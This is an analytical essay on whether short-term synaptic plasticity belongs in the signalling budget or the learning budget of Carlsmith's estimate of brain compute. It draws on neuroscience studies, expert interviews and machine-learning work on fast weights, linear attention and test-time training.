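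Most of this evidence comes from models and brain slices, and results from slices may not hold in intact brains. The calyx of Held, for example, depresses in slices but apparently not in living animals. Abbott and Regehr describe an experiment in intact rats in which a whisker moved four times per second while an electrode recorded from inside a neuron in the matching part of the cortex. The neuron fired only during the first second. Later movements still produced responses, but they were too small to trigger a spike. This kind of adaptation lets an animal ignore a repeated stimulus and notice a new one.

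Abbott and Regehr attribute the adaptation to depression at synapses from the thalamus, the relay through which whisker signals reach the cortex. *Short-term depression at thalamocortical synapses contributes to rapid adaptation* supports this explanation for only part of the adaptation. Recordings in the thalamus showed that some adaptation had happened before the signal reached the cortex. But adaptation was stronger and recovered more slowly in the cortex than in the thalamus, and the stimulation didn't change the cortical neurons' resting voltage or electrical resistance. Depression at the synapses is therefore a good explanation for the rest.

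*Thalamocortical synapses in the cat visual system in vivo are weak* reports recordings from living cats that show how quickly such synapses can weaken. In one pair of connected cells, a spike that followed a pause of more than 150 milliseconds raised the cortical neuron's voltage by 1.8 millivolts, while a spike within 10 milliseconds of the previous one raised it by only 0.70 millivolts.

### A network that computes by changing its synapses

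Real circuits have both recurrent connections and changing synapses, so it is hard to tell how much the synapses contribute. Aitken, Mihalas and Mongillo (2023), in *Neural population dynamics of computing with synaptic modulations*, removed the recurrent connections. In their multi-plasticity network, signals pass in one direction through an input, a hidden and an output layer. Each weight W_ij between the input and hidden layers has a modulation M_ij, which makes the effective weight W_ij(1 + M_ij). Training sets the W's, which then stay fixed. M starts at zero for each sequence and changes at every step:

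M_ij ← λM_ij + η·h_i·x_j

Here x_j is the activity of input unit j and h_i is the activity of hidden unit i. The constant λ sets how slowly the modulation fades, and η sets the size and direction of each change. In a second version, which represents short-term plasticity, the update depends only on the sending unit's activity, x_j. If M stayed at zero, the network would respond to the current input alone, so anything the network retains from earlier inputs must be stored in M.

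The main task was to receive a sequence of 20 inputs, most of them evidence for one of two classes, and then report which class had more. Both versions learned to do this almost perfectly, but they stored the running tally in a different place from a recurrent network. In a simple recurrent network, the tally accounted for 53% of the variation in hidden activity and the current input for 19%. In the multi-plasticity network, the figures were 21% and 87%, and the tally was in the modulations. When Aitken and colleagues added a delay before the answer, a decoder that read the hidden activity dropped almost to chance during the delay. It recovered to near-perfect accuracy when the signal to answer arrived. (The synaptic theory of working memory relies on the same principle.)

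Across 19 tasks modelled on neuroscience experiments, the network performed about as well as the recurrent ones. It also forgot less of an old task after training on a new one. For inputs from an unfamiliar class, a decoder could separate the network's final states with 99.8% accuracy, compared with 81.2% for a GRU, a more elaborate recurrent network. The recurrent networks performed slightly better under heavy noise.

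The multi-plasticity network achieved this with about a third as many trained parameters as the simple recurrent network and a ninth as many as the GRU. This comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, because with 50 input and 100 hidden units it has 5,000 modulations to update at every step, while the hidden state of either recurrent network has only 100 values.

Most of these results come from the version that uses the activity of both units, which ordinary facilitation and depression don't do. The version that depends only on the sending unit did slightly worse in one comparison, with 98.0% accuracy against the main version's 99.7%, but it still matched the others on most of the 19 tasks. It did so even though its plasticity is very crude. The rule adds the same amount to every synapse from a given input, so the 5,000 modulations have only 50 different values at any moment.

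The changes don't have to be large, either. When Aitken and colleagues let each synapse in the main version change by at most 10% of its weight, accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 96.7%. But the network's time steps don't correspond to a specific number of milliseconds, so these results show that such a computation is possible, not that the brain does it.

*Local credit assignment through short-term synaptic states in spiking networks* (Diaz and Hesse, 2026) uses a more biologically realistic model, with spiking neurons and Tsodyks-Markram synapses. The networks received one of two brief cues, then an identical burst of input 800 milliseconds later, and had to report which cue they had received. At the start, no neuron responded more to one cue than to the other, so training had to find weights that made each cue leave a different trace in the synapses. A training rule that accounted for how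 spikes affect u and x reached an accuracy of 0.95, while a similar rule that ignored this effect stayed at chance. Learning produced lasting weights, which u and x used on each trial to hold a temporary trace of the cue.

### What two experts told Carlsmith

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019* (2019), Carlsmith asked whether one FLOP could represent a spike through a synapse. Pearlmutter, a computer scientist at Maynooth University, replied that deep neural networks do it that way, but that in the brain the probability of neurotransmitter release depends on recent spikes at the same synapse. He was unsure how many FLOPs this would add, but thought it might not be many, because a synapse probably stores very little state. The Tsodyks-Markram model, which uses two variables and the time of the last spike, is consistent with that.

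Pearlmutter discussed learning separately. His best guess was that making a fixed system learn would double the compute, because known methods such as backpropagation (the standard way to train neural networks) add roughly that much. He therefore counted history-dependent release as part of the compute for a spike, whereas Carlsmith lists short-term plasticity under learning.

Marblestone's higher guess of 10 to 100 FLOPs allowed for a synapse that "decides" the effect of each spike. In the notes that Open Philanthropy published, he compared such a synapse to a machine with dozens of internal states. But he would have found thousands of FLOPs per spike very strange, because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms, each partly random.

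Neither conversation dealt with whether short-term plasticity is a form of learning. Pearlmutter also warned that intuitions about how much detail a brain model needs are not very reliable. The two experts' remarks are more useful as rough guesses about how much compute short-term plasticity takes than as evidence for how to classify it.

### Does a fixed rule that fades rule out learning?

Having a fixed update rule doesn't make a process computation rather than learning, because many learning rules are fixed too. Backpropagation uses the same formula on the first training example as on the millionth. The main rule in the multi-plasticity network is a Hebbian learning rule, which changes a connection according to the activity at both ends, with a decay added. Aitken and colleagues also ran the network with λ = 1, so the modulations never faded. Many people would call that version learning,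 although it differs from the original only in the value of λ.

How quickly a synaptic change fades is a matter of degree, and even the early phase of long-term strengthening can disappear within a few hours. Barzon, Busiello and Nicoletti (2025), in *Plasticity-induced multistability on fast and slow timescales enables optimal information encoding*, gave a model circuit a single plasticity rule with decay and varied the rule's speed. When the plasticity was slower than the changes in the input, it could tune the circuit so that its activity carried the most information about the input. When the plasticity was faster, it let the circuit distinguish the order in which inputs arrived. The same rule therefore supported both tuning to the input, which sounds like learning, and telling sequences apart, which sounds like computation.

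A defender of the view could count a trace as state if it fades before the task ends. This helps in clear cases, but the same trace can then change category from one task to another. Augmentation, with a time constant of 5 to 10 seconds, would be state during a ten-minute conversation but a lasting change during a half-second glance.

A short-term change can also lead to a change in the long-term weight. In the artificial synapse that Liu and Grollier designed, a fast variable tracks the joint activity of two neurons. The network settles once on its own and once with its output nudged towards the right answer, and the difference in the fast variable between the two determines the change in the long-term weight. In one version the fast variable also affects signals while the network runs, and in another it is used only for learning. In both versions it changes during inference and doesn't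 persist between examples, so Liu and Grollier's two questions would group it with neural activity. Their synapse is a hardware design, and its fast variable depends on the receiving neuron, while u and x don't. Still, it shows that the answers to the two questions don't establish what a variable is for.

The constants of a real synapse may also change during a task. Chemical messengers often reduce the probability of release, and Abbott and Regehr point out that this can turn a low-pass filter into one that favours intermediate rates. Their example comes from the hearing pathway of birds, where the drug baclofen activates receptors that reduce release. Normally, only the first two pulses of a rapid train made the receiving neuron fire. With baclofen, the first response was much weaker, but all except three pulses made the neuron fire. In a model of that synapse, U would be one more variable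 to update.

A more useful criterion may be whether the task can still be done if the change stops. Engineers can freeze the weights of a trained network and it will still do its task. By contrast, a depressing synapse with u and x held at their average values would no longer favour onsets, and the multi-plasticity network couldn't keep a tally with M held at zero. By this test, short-term plasticity is part of running computation whenever the task in progress depends on it. But so is the plasticity in the Hebbian version of the multi-plasticity network, and so is any learning quick enough to help with the task at hand, such as learning a stranger's name at the start of a conversation and using it at the end.

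## The view that fast synaptic change belongs in the learning budget

Someone who learns a stranger's name and forgets it an hour later has still learned it. Learning doesn't have to be permanent, so short-term plasticity shouldn't be excluded from the learning budget just because it fades. The argument for including it is that experience changes a connection, and until the change fades, it stores information about that experience that later behaviour uses.

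A facilitating synapse can do all of this. The extra transmitter it releases after a burst carries information about the burst, and the spiking networks that Diaz and Hesse trained used such traces to indicate which cue they had received.

But neurons that keep firing after a cue also store information about it that later behaviour can use. Few people would call the firing itself learning. To distinguish learning from persistent firing, a defender of this view has to say that learning changes the connections between neurons as well as the activity that passes through them.

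### A static network as the baseline

That suggests using a network whose synaptic weights never change as the baseline. Its neurons can still respond to inputs and even hold a memory by continuing to fire. Against that baseline, any change in a real synapse's weight counts as learning, however brief.

One advantage of this view is that it doesn't require a cutoff for how long a synaptic change must last to count as learning. Synaptic changes fade over milliseconds to years, and any cutoff in this range looks arbitrary. Carlsmith describes short-term plasticity as lasting from hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds and calls everything longer long-term. That would make post-tetanic potentiation a long-term change, although Zucker and Regehr treat it as short-term. The disagreement doesn't affect Carlsmith's estimate, because he counts both short-term and long-term changes as learning.

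The baseline is also easy to cost, at one addition per spike, and a modeller can then ask what each further process adds.

The drawback of this view is that it can put two ways of doing the same job in different categories. Carlsmith suggests that firing patterns in a network with static weights might store short-term memories, and he thinks the signalling budget already covers these patterns. Suppose somebody keeps a phone number in mind for two seconds. This view counts the memory as signalling if the neurons keep firing, but as learning if they fall silent and leave the number in facilitated synapses, even though the person would notice no difference. A defender can reply that an estimate built from the brain's mechanisms has to count mechanisms, and that these two need different models. That is a good reply about accounting, but it makes "learning" refer to where a change happens, regardless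 of what the change does for the person.

### How Carlsmith defines learning

Carlsmith treats synaptic transmission as a function that turns arriving spikes into effects on the receiving neuron, and firing decisions as a function that turns those effects into new spikes. He first estimates the compute needed when both functions are fixed, which is the static baseline. He then observes that experience changes the functions in a way that "improves task performance and stores task-relevant information", and he calls these changes learning.

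His list of the processes involved starts with short-term plasticity and also includes much slower ones, such as the growth and death of dendritic spines (small bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit).

Short-term plasticity fits one part of his definition better than the other. It can clearly store task-relevant information, but whether it improves performance depends on the comparison. Practice makes a person better at tomorrow's attempt, which facilitation that has faded overnight can't do. But within a single trial, Diaz and Hesse's networks performed better than they could have with no trace of the cue.

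Whether fast synaptic change counts as learning also depends largely on the transmission function's input. Carlsmith's one-FLOP model takes only the latest spike as input, so a synapse that responds differently to the next spike must have a new function. The Tsodyks-Markram equations take the whole recent spike train as input, so the same function can give different responses to the two spikes.

Carlsmith's wording would allow short-term plasticity to count as either signalling or learning. His learning category covers processes involved in learning and memory formation only where standard neuron signalling hasn't already covered them, so its contents depend partly on how detailed the model of transmission is. If he had included the effect of recent spikes in that model, as Pearlmutter's answer suggested, his signalling budget would have covered short-term plasticity. He also accepts in a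 note that his categories plausibly overlap, since much ordinary signalling may serve what people would normally call learning. His classification mainly reflects the order in which he added up the compute, so it is only weak evidence about what short-term plasticity is.

Carlsmith also explains why someone might leave much of learning out of an estimate. Tying your shoes takes little learning once you know how, and many tasks are over before the slower mechanisms take effect. But in a note he makes an exception for short-term plasticity, because it is fairly fast and may contribute to working memory, which many tasks require. A study from the Picower Institute for Learning and Memory gives some support for the link to working memory. According to Neuroscience News' *Holding Information in Mind May Mean Storing It Among Synapses*, only the study's models with short-term plasticity produced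 activity like that recorded from an animal doing a working memory task.

In the end, Carlsmith budgets for every form of learning, because learning new tasks is itself something the brain can do.

### The argument from slowness

Carlsmith expects many of the processes on his list to need little compute because they are slow or rare. Spine growth is a strong example. He cites a study in which adult mice lost and gained 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines over two weeks. Even at 0.1 spikes per second, a synapse receives about 120,000 spikes in that time. If 5% of spines disappear and another 5% appear, that is one event per ten synapses, or per 1.2 million spikes. A model could use a million FLOPs on each event and still add less than one FLOP per spike. People may differ from mice, and the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that networks of neurons can rewire themselves over tens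 of minutes, but the margin is very large.

The argument also works fairly well for many long-term changes in synaptic weights. Some require the cell to build new receptors or ion channels, which probably limits how often they can happen. Others need unusual activity to set them off. An early demonstration of lasting strengthening, for example, used several-second trains of stimuli. Some chemical messengers take seconds or longer to act because they have to diffuse, and biologists call gene transcription "rapid" when it happens within minutes. A brain that stores information for years also needs some of its synapses to stay fairly stable.

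None of this applies to facilitation and depression. In the standard equations, u and x change at every spike, so there is one event per spike instead of one per million spikes. The changes use calcium and vesicles that are already in the terminal, and they don't need to be stable, because they normally fade.

Carlsmith points out that some synaptic plasticity happens quickly, through rapid changes in calcium or transmitter, and that even a slow change may depend on variables that need frequent updates. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, for example, the order and timing of spikes in two neurons determine whether their connection strengthens or weakens. The change can last for a long time, but it depends on timing differences of only a few milliseconds.

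How long a change lasts doesn't determine how often it happens. Augmentation, for example, fades slowly, but every spike in a burst adds to it, so a model has to update it as often as it updates transmission.

The same tension appears in Carlsmith's figures. His lowest budget for learning is less than one FLOP per spike, which he explains by saying that learning may happen on slow timescales. But in an appendix, his best guess is that short-term plasticity alone needs at least a few FLOPs per spike. He says that keeping the whole estimate below 1e15 FLOP/s would then require fewer than about 3e14 spikes through synapses per second, which implies that "a few" means roughly three. Slow timescales don't justify the lower figure, because short-term plasticity is fast. That figure could still be right if a brain model can do without short-term plasticity, or if one operation can cover several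 spikes, as it might if only firing rates matter.

### What the other learning models include

To estimate how much compute learning requires, Carlsmith compares several existing models, relying mostly on comments from experts. None of them is a model of facilitation and depression.

| Learning model | Carlsmith's rough cost | Does it include short-term plasticity? |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian rules | 3 to 5 FLOPs per synaptic update | Only an associative form, if the changes fade quickly |
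| First-order gradient descent | About 2 times a static network | No |
| Benna-Fusi synapses | About 2 to 30 times a model with one parameter per synapse | Not facilitation or depression as such |
| Node perturbation | Less than 2 times a static network | No |
| Second-order gradient descent | Much more, growing as a polynomial of network size | No |

The Hebbian figure draws on the work of Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations and often uses a rule of this kind. The figure is in FLOPs per update, and a synapse can update more often than spikes arrive. If it updates whenever either neuron fires, and both fire equally often, the rule takes 6 to 10 FLOPs per arriving spike.

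A Hebbian rule with rapid decay, like the one in Aitken and colleagues' network, could describe associative short-term plasticity, but it is the wrong model for ordinary facilitation and depression.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, calculates how the network's error would change with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. First-order methods do this with a backward pass through the network that takes about as much compute as the forward pass, hence the factor of two. Three of Carlsmith's experts, Konrad Kording, Barak Pearlmutter and Blake Richards, favoured estimates in this range. The forward pass through a static network includes no short-term plasticity, and the backward pass only calculates changes to the lasting weights. A modeller who doubles the compute estimate for a static network has therefore accounted for long-term learning but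 not for facilitation or depression.

The doubling means something different if the forward pass already includes facilitation and depression. The learning procedure must then also calculate how a weight affects later responses through u and x, as Diaz and Hesse's successful training rule did. Carlsmith says the right baseline for these multipliers is a further question.

The Benna-Fusi model, which Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi published in 2016, gives each synapse several interacting variables that change at different speeds. It addresses the problem that the more easily a synapse changes to store new memories, the sooner it loses old ones. The model's purpose is to protect lasting memories. None of its variables represents a supply of transmitter that runs down and refills, although a fast variable might look like short-term plasticity because it fades quickly.

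The amount of compute it requires is very uncertain. Carlsmith cites a 2018 study by Kaplanis and colleagues in which adding 30 variables to every synapse in an artificial network increased the running time by only 1.5 to 2 times. But a computer may do many operations in parallel, so running time isn't a direct count of them, and the study doesn't rule out the higher figure.

From these comparisons, Carlsmith sets a middle budget of 1 to 10 FLOPs per spike. He says this would cover various estimates for short-term and Hebbian plasticity, as well as a doubling of the compute in the simplest model of transmission. A few FLOPs for short-term plasticity and 3 to 5 for a Hebbian update would fit within 10. His upper figure of 100 covers the compute-intensive version of the Benna-Fusi model, with some room for other complications. His range for learning as a whole is therefore 1 to 100 FLOPs per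 spike, the same as his range for transmission.

Several of the experts he consulted were sympathetic to that range. Richards thought it reasonable to add an order of magnitude for learning to an estimate of roughly one FLOP per spike. Others were agnostic or open to much higher figures, and Kording argued that the brain might also adjust its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses. These opinions are about learning in general, so they only indirectly support a figure for short-term plasticity. Counting the operations in the Tsodyks-Markram equations would be a more direct check.

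Carlsmith warns that learning would take much more compute if a model had to update every synapse at every time step, but the equations for facilitation and depression don't require that.

Energy use gives another rough comparison. Peter Lennie estimates that the neocortex uses 28% of its energy to maintain neurons' resting voltages, 13% to reverse the ion flows that spikes cause, and 13% for spiking itself. That leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If compute followed energy, adding learning would less than double the compute needed for signalling. But Carlsmith points out that a process can use very little energy and still take many FLOPs to model. The comparison is particularly unhelpful for short-term plasticity. This plasticity arises from calcium entry and vesicle release that transmission needs anyway, so there is no obvious way to divide the energy between transmitting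 a spike and changing the response to the next one.

### Sarpeshkar's split and Zador's estimate

The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar divided the compute differently in a 2010 estimate that Carlsmith discusses. He assumed 40 FLOPs per spike for filtering, at least 10 for learning, and at least one for multiplying by the synaptic weight. He rounded the sum to at least 50.

The filtering in this estimate comes from ion channels on the receiving neuron, which open and close over about 20 milliseconds after a spike, so the neuron's input rises and falls gradually instead of arriving in a single jump. This differs from the filtering that facilitation and depression perform. The 40 FLOPs are for modelling the gradual response, though Carlsmith isn't sure exactly what Sarpeshkar had in mind. Sarpeshkar describes learning as operations "over multiple spikes", which could include facilitation, but it's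 unclear from the passages Carlsmith quotes whether the 10 FLOPs cover it.

Sarpeshkar's filter preserves the effect of a spike for 20 milliseconds, yet he treats it as ordinary signal processing. This is a problem for anyone who counts every trace of past activity as learning. It is unclear why a trace in the sending terminal should be treated differently.

The static baseline offers a reasonable answer. In a simple filter, the effects of two spikes add together, but the second contributes what it would have contributed alone. With facilitation, the second spike contributes more because of the first, so only the filter is compatible with a fixed weight. This is probably the clearest principled distinction available to the learning view, though some receptors complicate it. The response of NMDA receptors, for instance, depends on the receiving neuron's voltage, so one input can change the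 effect of another without changing the strength of either synapse.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, worked with Natschläger and Maass on trainable dynamic synapses. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador* (2019), he says that a small number of FLOPs per spike should be enough to capture plasticity. He was describing rules that depend on activity in both connected neurons and on outside signals such as chemical messengers. These rules sound more like Hebbian learning than facilitation, so we can't assume that his figure includes both.

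Zador discussed short-term plasticity separately, as his favourite candidate for how information is kept for longer than a spike or the current it produces. Open Philanthropy's published notes also list slow NMDA currents and reverberating circuits, in which neurons keep one another active. His remarks support the idea that short-term plasticity stores information, but they don't show that it is learning, because a static network can also store information in reverberating circuits.

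Zador's estimate for the whole brain was simpler still. He multiplied 1e10 cortical neurons by 1,000 connections each and one spike per second, which gives 1e13 spikes through synapses per second, and he put the compute at 1e13 FLOP/s. That is one FLOP per spike, with nothing added for short-term plasticity or longer-lasting learning. He said that gut feeling and scientific taste shaped his views on which mechanisms matter. He probably left plasticity out because the calculation was rough, since he had allowed a few FLOPs per spike for it elsewhere in the same conversation.

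## The view that the division is a matter of definition

People who count short-term plasticity as running computation and people who count it as learning could agree on every measurement, including how much u and x change at each spike, how quickly they return to rest, and which responses depend on them. If they still disagree about how to classify short-term plasticity, they may only be using the word "learning" differently.

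On this view, nothing in a synapse marks a boundary between computing and learning. People expect one because programmers build one into computers.

### The "mechanistic wall"

Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University, made the biological half of this argument to Carlsmith. She studies the stomatogastric ganglion, a circuit of about 30 neurons that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and their relatives. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020), she said experimenters and theorists sometimes act as though a "mechanistic wall" separated short-term, middle-term and long-term changes in the nervous system.

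She thought the division came partly from the way people run experiments. A lab that measures a circuit after two hours and again after two days can report a two-hour effect and a two-day effect, but the lab chose those times, and the underlying processes may have quite different time constants.

Limited computing power also played a part. A simulation that follows fast events needs very small time steps, and at a tenth of a millisecond per step, one hour of activity takes 36 million steps. This put great pressure on modellers with slow computers to treat fast and slow processes separately. Marder said the separation was necessary at the time, whether or not it made biological sense, and that it left ingrained beliefs in the field. She said the nervous system moves seamlessly between milliseconds and years, and that fast and slow processes influence each other.

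Synapses fit this description fairly well. Facilitation, augmentation and post-tetanic potentiation together cover timescales from tens of milliseconds to several minutes. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe changes in the receiving neuron that extend this range. Joint activity in two neurons can alter the receiving neuron's receptors within seconds, and calcium entering that neuron can trigger the production of proteins that help these changes last.

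Marder's remark is an expert's judgement about nervous systems in general, and she didn't discuss facilitation or depression. The mechanisms also differ, even though their durations form a continuous range. Biologists can distinguish running out of vesicles from adding receptors, which happens on the other side of the synapse. There are real boundaries between mechanisms, but none is obviously the boundary between computing and learning.

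Carlsmith also asked Marder whether slow chemical messengers would take little compute to model, and she replied that it depends on how accurate the model has to be. A modeller can work out how the slow processes affect the fast ones, hold that effect fixed, and compute only the fast ones. This works only while the circuit is stationary, and the modeller has to choose the period over which to treat it as stationary. Anyone who writes U, τ_F and τ_D as constants in the Tsodyks-Markram model has made this choice, which may be harmless over a few seconds but wrong over a week of practice.

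### Weights that change during processing

A computer stores a network's weights and activations in the same way, as arrays of numbers. They differ in how the program uses them. Training code writes to the weights, while inference code normally only reads them.

Theorists have long known that a network with fixed connections can simulate one whose synapses change. Irie and Gershman point out that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts considered synapses that change with use in their 1943 paper on artificial neural networks, and proposed replacing them with loops of neurons with fixed connections.

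Later researchers instead let some weights change while the network was processing its input, and these became known as fast weights. In 1981 Christoph von der Malsburg defined a connection's strength as a slow weight multiplied by a fast one. The Tsodyks-Markram response A·u·x has the same form, with A as the slow part and ux as the fast part. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut added the slow and fast weights rather than multiplying them, and trained both by the same procedure at different speeds.

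In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one network, the slow network, to control the weights of another, the fast network. Ordinary training sets the slow network's weights, which then stay fixed. As each input arrives, the slow network calculates a change to the fast network's weights, so those weights hold a short-term memory of the input. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, note that no earlier network had learned by gradient descent to change another network's weights in this way.

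### Attention as a weight change

Schlag and colleagues showed that this design is nearly identical to a simplified form of attention, the operation that lets a language model use earlier text. For each token t (a word or piece of a word), fixed trained matrices produce a key vector k_t, a value vector v_t and a query vector q_t. The layer compares the current query with every key so far and adds up the corresponding values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better.

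A transformer, the usual design for a language model, also passes the matches through a function called softmax, which sharpens the differences between them. Without softmax, the output is

y_t = Σ_{i≤t} v_i (k_iᵀq_t)

where k_iᵀq_t is a single number, the match between key i and the current query. The query is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sum:

y_t = (Σ_{i≤t} v_i k_iᵀ) q_t = W_t q_t

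Each v_i k_iᵀ is an outer product, a matrix that contains every number in v_i multiplied by every number in k_i. The sum W_t is also a matrix, and each new token adds one term to it:

W_t = W_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

Suppose two tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the values (2, 5) and (4, 1), and the query is (1, 0.5). The query's dot products with the keys are 1 and 0.5, so the output of attention is 1 × (2, 5) + 0.5 × (4, 1) = (4, 5.5). The outer products of each value with its key add up to a matrix with rows (2, 4) and (5, 1). Multiplying that matrix by the query also gives (4, 5.5).

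This layer can be described as attention, with frozen weights and a computation that uses stored past activations. It can also be described as fast weights, with connections that change by the product of the activity at their two ends, which is a Hebbian rule. Both descriptions give the same outputs for every possible input, so nobody could tell from the layer's behaviour which was right.

If the old matrix shrinks a little at every step, the update becomes W_t = λW_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ, with λ slightly below 1. Irie and Gershman list this as the rule of RetNet, a language-model design. It is closely related to the rule in the multi-plasticity network, and it resembles associative short-term plasticity. It resembles ordinary facilitation less, because facilitation depends only on the sending neuron.

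The two procedures take different amounts of compute, however. If keys and values each contain d numbers, attention takes about 4dt FLOPs at token t, because it goes through all t keys and values again. Updating and using the matrix takes about 4d² FLOPs, however long the text is. With d = 64, attention takes about 256,000 FLOPs at the thousandth token and the matrix about 16,000, although attention takes fewer for the first 63 tokens. Anyone estimating compute therefore has to specify which procedure the system carries out, even if both give the same answer.

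The exact equivalence also depends on leaving out softmax. An ordinary transformer keeps every key and value, so its memory grows with the text. The fast-weight matrix has a fixed size, and if each key has d numbers, it can hold at most d associations without interference. Irie and Gershman report that transformers still do much better than fast-weight networks at retrieving precise details.

### Context as a weight change

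A language model given a few worked examples in its prompt can often continue the pattern, even though its weights haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed in *Learning without training* that a prompt's effect on a block of an ordinary transformer is mathematically the same as a small change to the block's weights.

The proof is short. In each block, attention passes a vector to a small network, which begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Call this vector a when the model sees no earlier text, and a + δ when it does. The context then changes the result from Wa to W(a + δ). Without any context, adding the matrix

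ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ/‖a‖²

to W has the same effect, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and so ΔW·a = Wδ. This is another outer product. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to newer transformer designs and tests it on Gemma 3 and Falcon models. With the calculated changes in place and no context, the models generated the same tokens as the originals did with context. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) also broadens the theorem, and its weight change is still a single outer product.

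Dherin and colleagues call the weight change "implicit" because the computer never carries it out. It therefore adds no FLOPs beyond those used to run the model on the context. The required ΔW also depends on the token the model is processing, so one fixed change to the weights wouldn't generally replace the context for every token.

The translation is too general to show that a model is learning. It works for any prompt, even in an untrained network. Dherin and colleagues point out that any series of additions to a matrix can be written as gradient descent on some loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce). In a simplified case with linear attention and specially chosen weights, they do recover one step of gradient descent on a real prediction error. But the general result shows only that the same output can be attributed to either a change in input or a change in weights. A facilitated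 synapse differs from this case in that its strength has physically changed.

The idea that a network can learn with frozen weights is older than large language models. Irie and Gershman cite work from 2001 in which Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network to fit new functions from examples in its input. They also suggest another comparison with the brain, in which training the slow weights could correspond to evolution, and changes in the fast weights to what an animal learns during its life. On that comparison, a person does all their learning during "inference", so we can't use the machine-learning terms to decide whether short-term plasticity counts as computation or learning.

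### Layers that train while they run

Some recent networks change their weights while they process input, a method called test-time training. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, studied layers that contain a small network with fast weights. As tokens arrive, gradient descent trains this inner network to map each key to its value. The layer then feeds the query into the updated network to get its output.

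Engineers usually describe this as memorising the input, which implies that training the inner network better should help. But extra training steps during inference improved the fit and made the final results worse. The group then retrained the models from scratch with the direction of every step reversed, so that each one made the fit worse. The language model's perplexity (a measure of error, so lower is better) fell from 16.43 to 16.19, and an image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.3% to 79.6%.

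They explain this by proving that such layers compute a form of linear attention if the inner network's last step is linear. Reversing the direction only changes a sign, which the trained matrices can compensate for. A process that looked like learning because it had a loss and used gradient descent can therefore also be described as attention.

The reversal experiment is less informative about learning from errors. The loss in these models rewards the inner network for an output that lines up with the value, and the resulting signal is the value itself, with no comparison between the output and a target. DeltaNet, which Schlag and colleagues proposed, does make that comparison:

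W_t = W_{t−1} + η(v_t − W_{t−1}k_t)k_tᵀ

The term in brackets is the difference between the value the layer should store and the one it would currently retrieve, and η sets the size of the correction. If the layer already has the right value, nothing changes. Irie and Gershman report that this rule consistently beats simple addition on many tasks.

Papers on test-time training generally count the weight changes as part of the cost of inference:

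- Liu, Elflein and colleagues measure how many tokens a layer processes per second during inference. The original test-time training layer managed 4.3 million, and plain linear attention, computed in parallel, managed 124.6 million with a perplexity of 16.80. One simplified layer went from 11.0 million to 30.2 million just by computing the same function in parallel, so speed is a poor guide to the number of operations.
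- *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) reports the time taken to process a prompt as inference latency. It reports the cost of the earlier training separately, in both time and FLOPs. During inference, the method can run on software built for training ordinary transformers.
- *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) compares 32 steps of gradient descent on the user's text with other ways to spend the same number of FLOPs, such as generating more "thinking" tokens or producing several answers and choosing the best. Weight changes and extra text come out of the same budget.

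This accounting treats whatever the system does while handling a user's input as inference, whether or not it changes any weights. Applied to a brain, the same rule would count short-term plasticity as running computation. It would also count a child's years of learning to talk as running computation, unless somebody first decided when the brain's training ended.

### Models that draw the line explicitly

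Designers of artificial synapses can choose whether a short-term variable is used only for learning or also for running the network. Liu and Grollier's synapse has a fast variable, w, and a long-term weight, M. A switch controls when changes in w pass into M, and the designers reset w between examples. In the version that uses w only for learning, they can turn w off whenever the network isn't learning. In the version where w also affects signals, turning it off would change the network's output.

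Liu, Luo and Grecos (2026), in *Purin*, added a form of short-term plasticity to ordinary image classifiers. A factor between 0.8 and 1.2 multiplies each unit's output, changes with the unit's activity after every image, and drifts back towards a default value. The long-term weights change only at the end of each training batch, when the factor also resets. At inference, the factor keeps changing while the long-term weights stay fixed. *Purin* distinguishes its method from test-time training on this basis.

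The division is clear in this design, but it comes from the training schedule. With a batch of b images, each recovery step multiplies the factor's distance from its default by e^(−1/b), so the time constant is b images. Doubling the batch size therefore makes the "short-term" change last twice as long.

*Nested Learning* (2025) sorts the parts of a learning system into levels by how often they update, instead of drawing a single line between running computation and learning. If two parts update equally often but one's update depends on the other's current value, the other ranks as faster. In the Tsodyks-Markram model, u and x both change at every spike, but the update to x depends on the new value of u, so u would rank as faster. The constants U, τ_F and τ_D would rank as slower than both, and the growth of new spines as slower still. This ordering is useful for estimating compute, but it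 doesn't determine which level is the first to count as learning.

### Four possible tests for learning

Anyone who does want a line between computation and learning needs a rule for drawing it. One could ask how long a change lasts, whether it survives into the next task, whether an error or reward signal guides it, or whether it affects later tasks. These tests give different answers, as a comparison of four kinds of change shows:

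| Test | Facilitation | Long-term Hebbian strengthening | DeltaNet's fast weights, cleared after each text | Liu and Grollier's w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it last more than a minute? | No | Yes | Only if the text takes that long | Not necessarily; it lasts for one example |
| Does it survive into the next task? | Only if the task starts soon | Yes | No | No |
| Does an error or reward signal guide it? | No | No | Yes | Indirectly, when the output is nudged towards the right answer |
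| Does it affect later tasks? | Sometimes | Yes | No | Yes, by changing M |

Duration gives a clear answer only after somebody has chosen a cutoff. Facilitation fails at one minute and would pass at 50 milliseconds.

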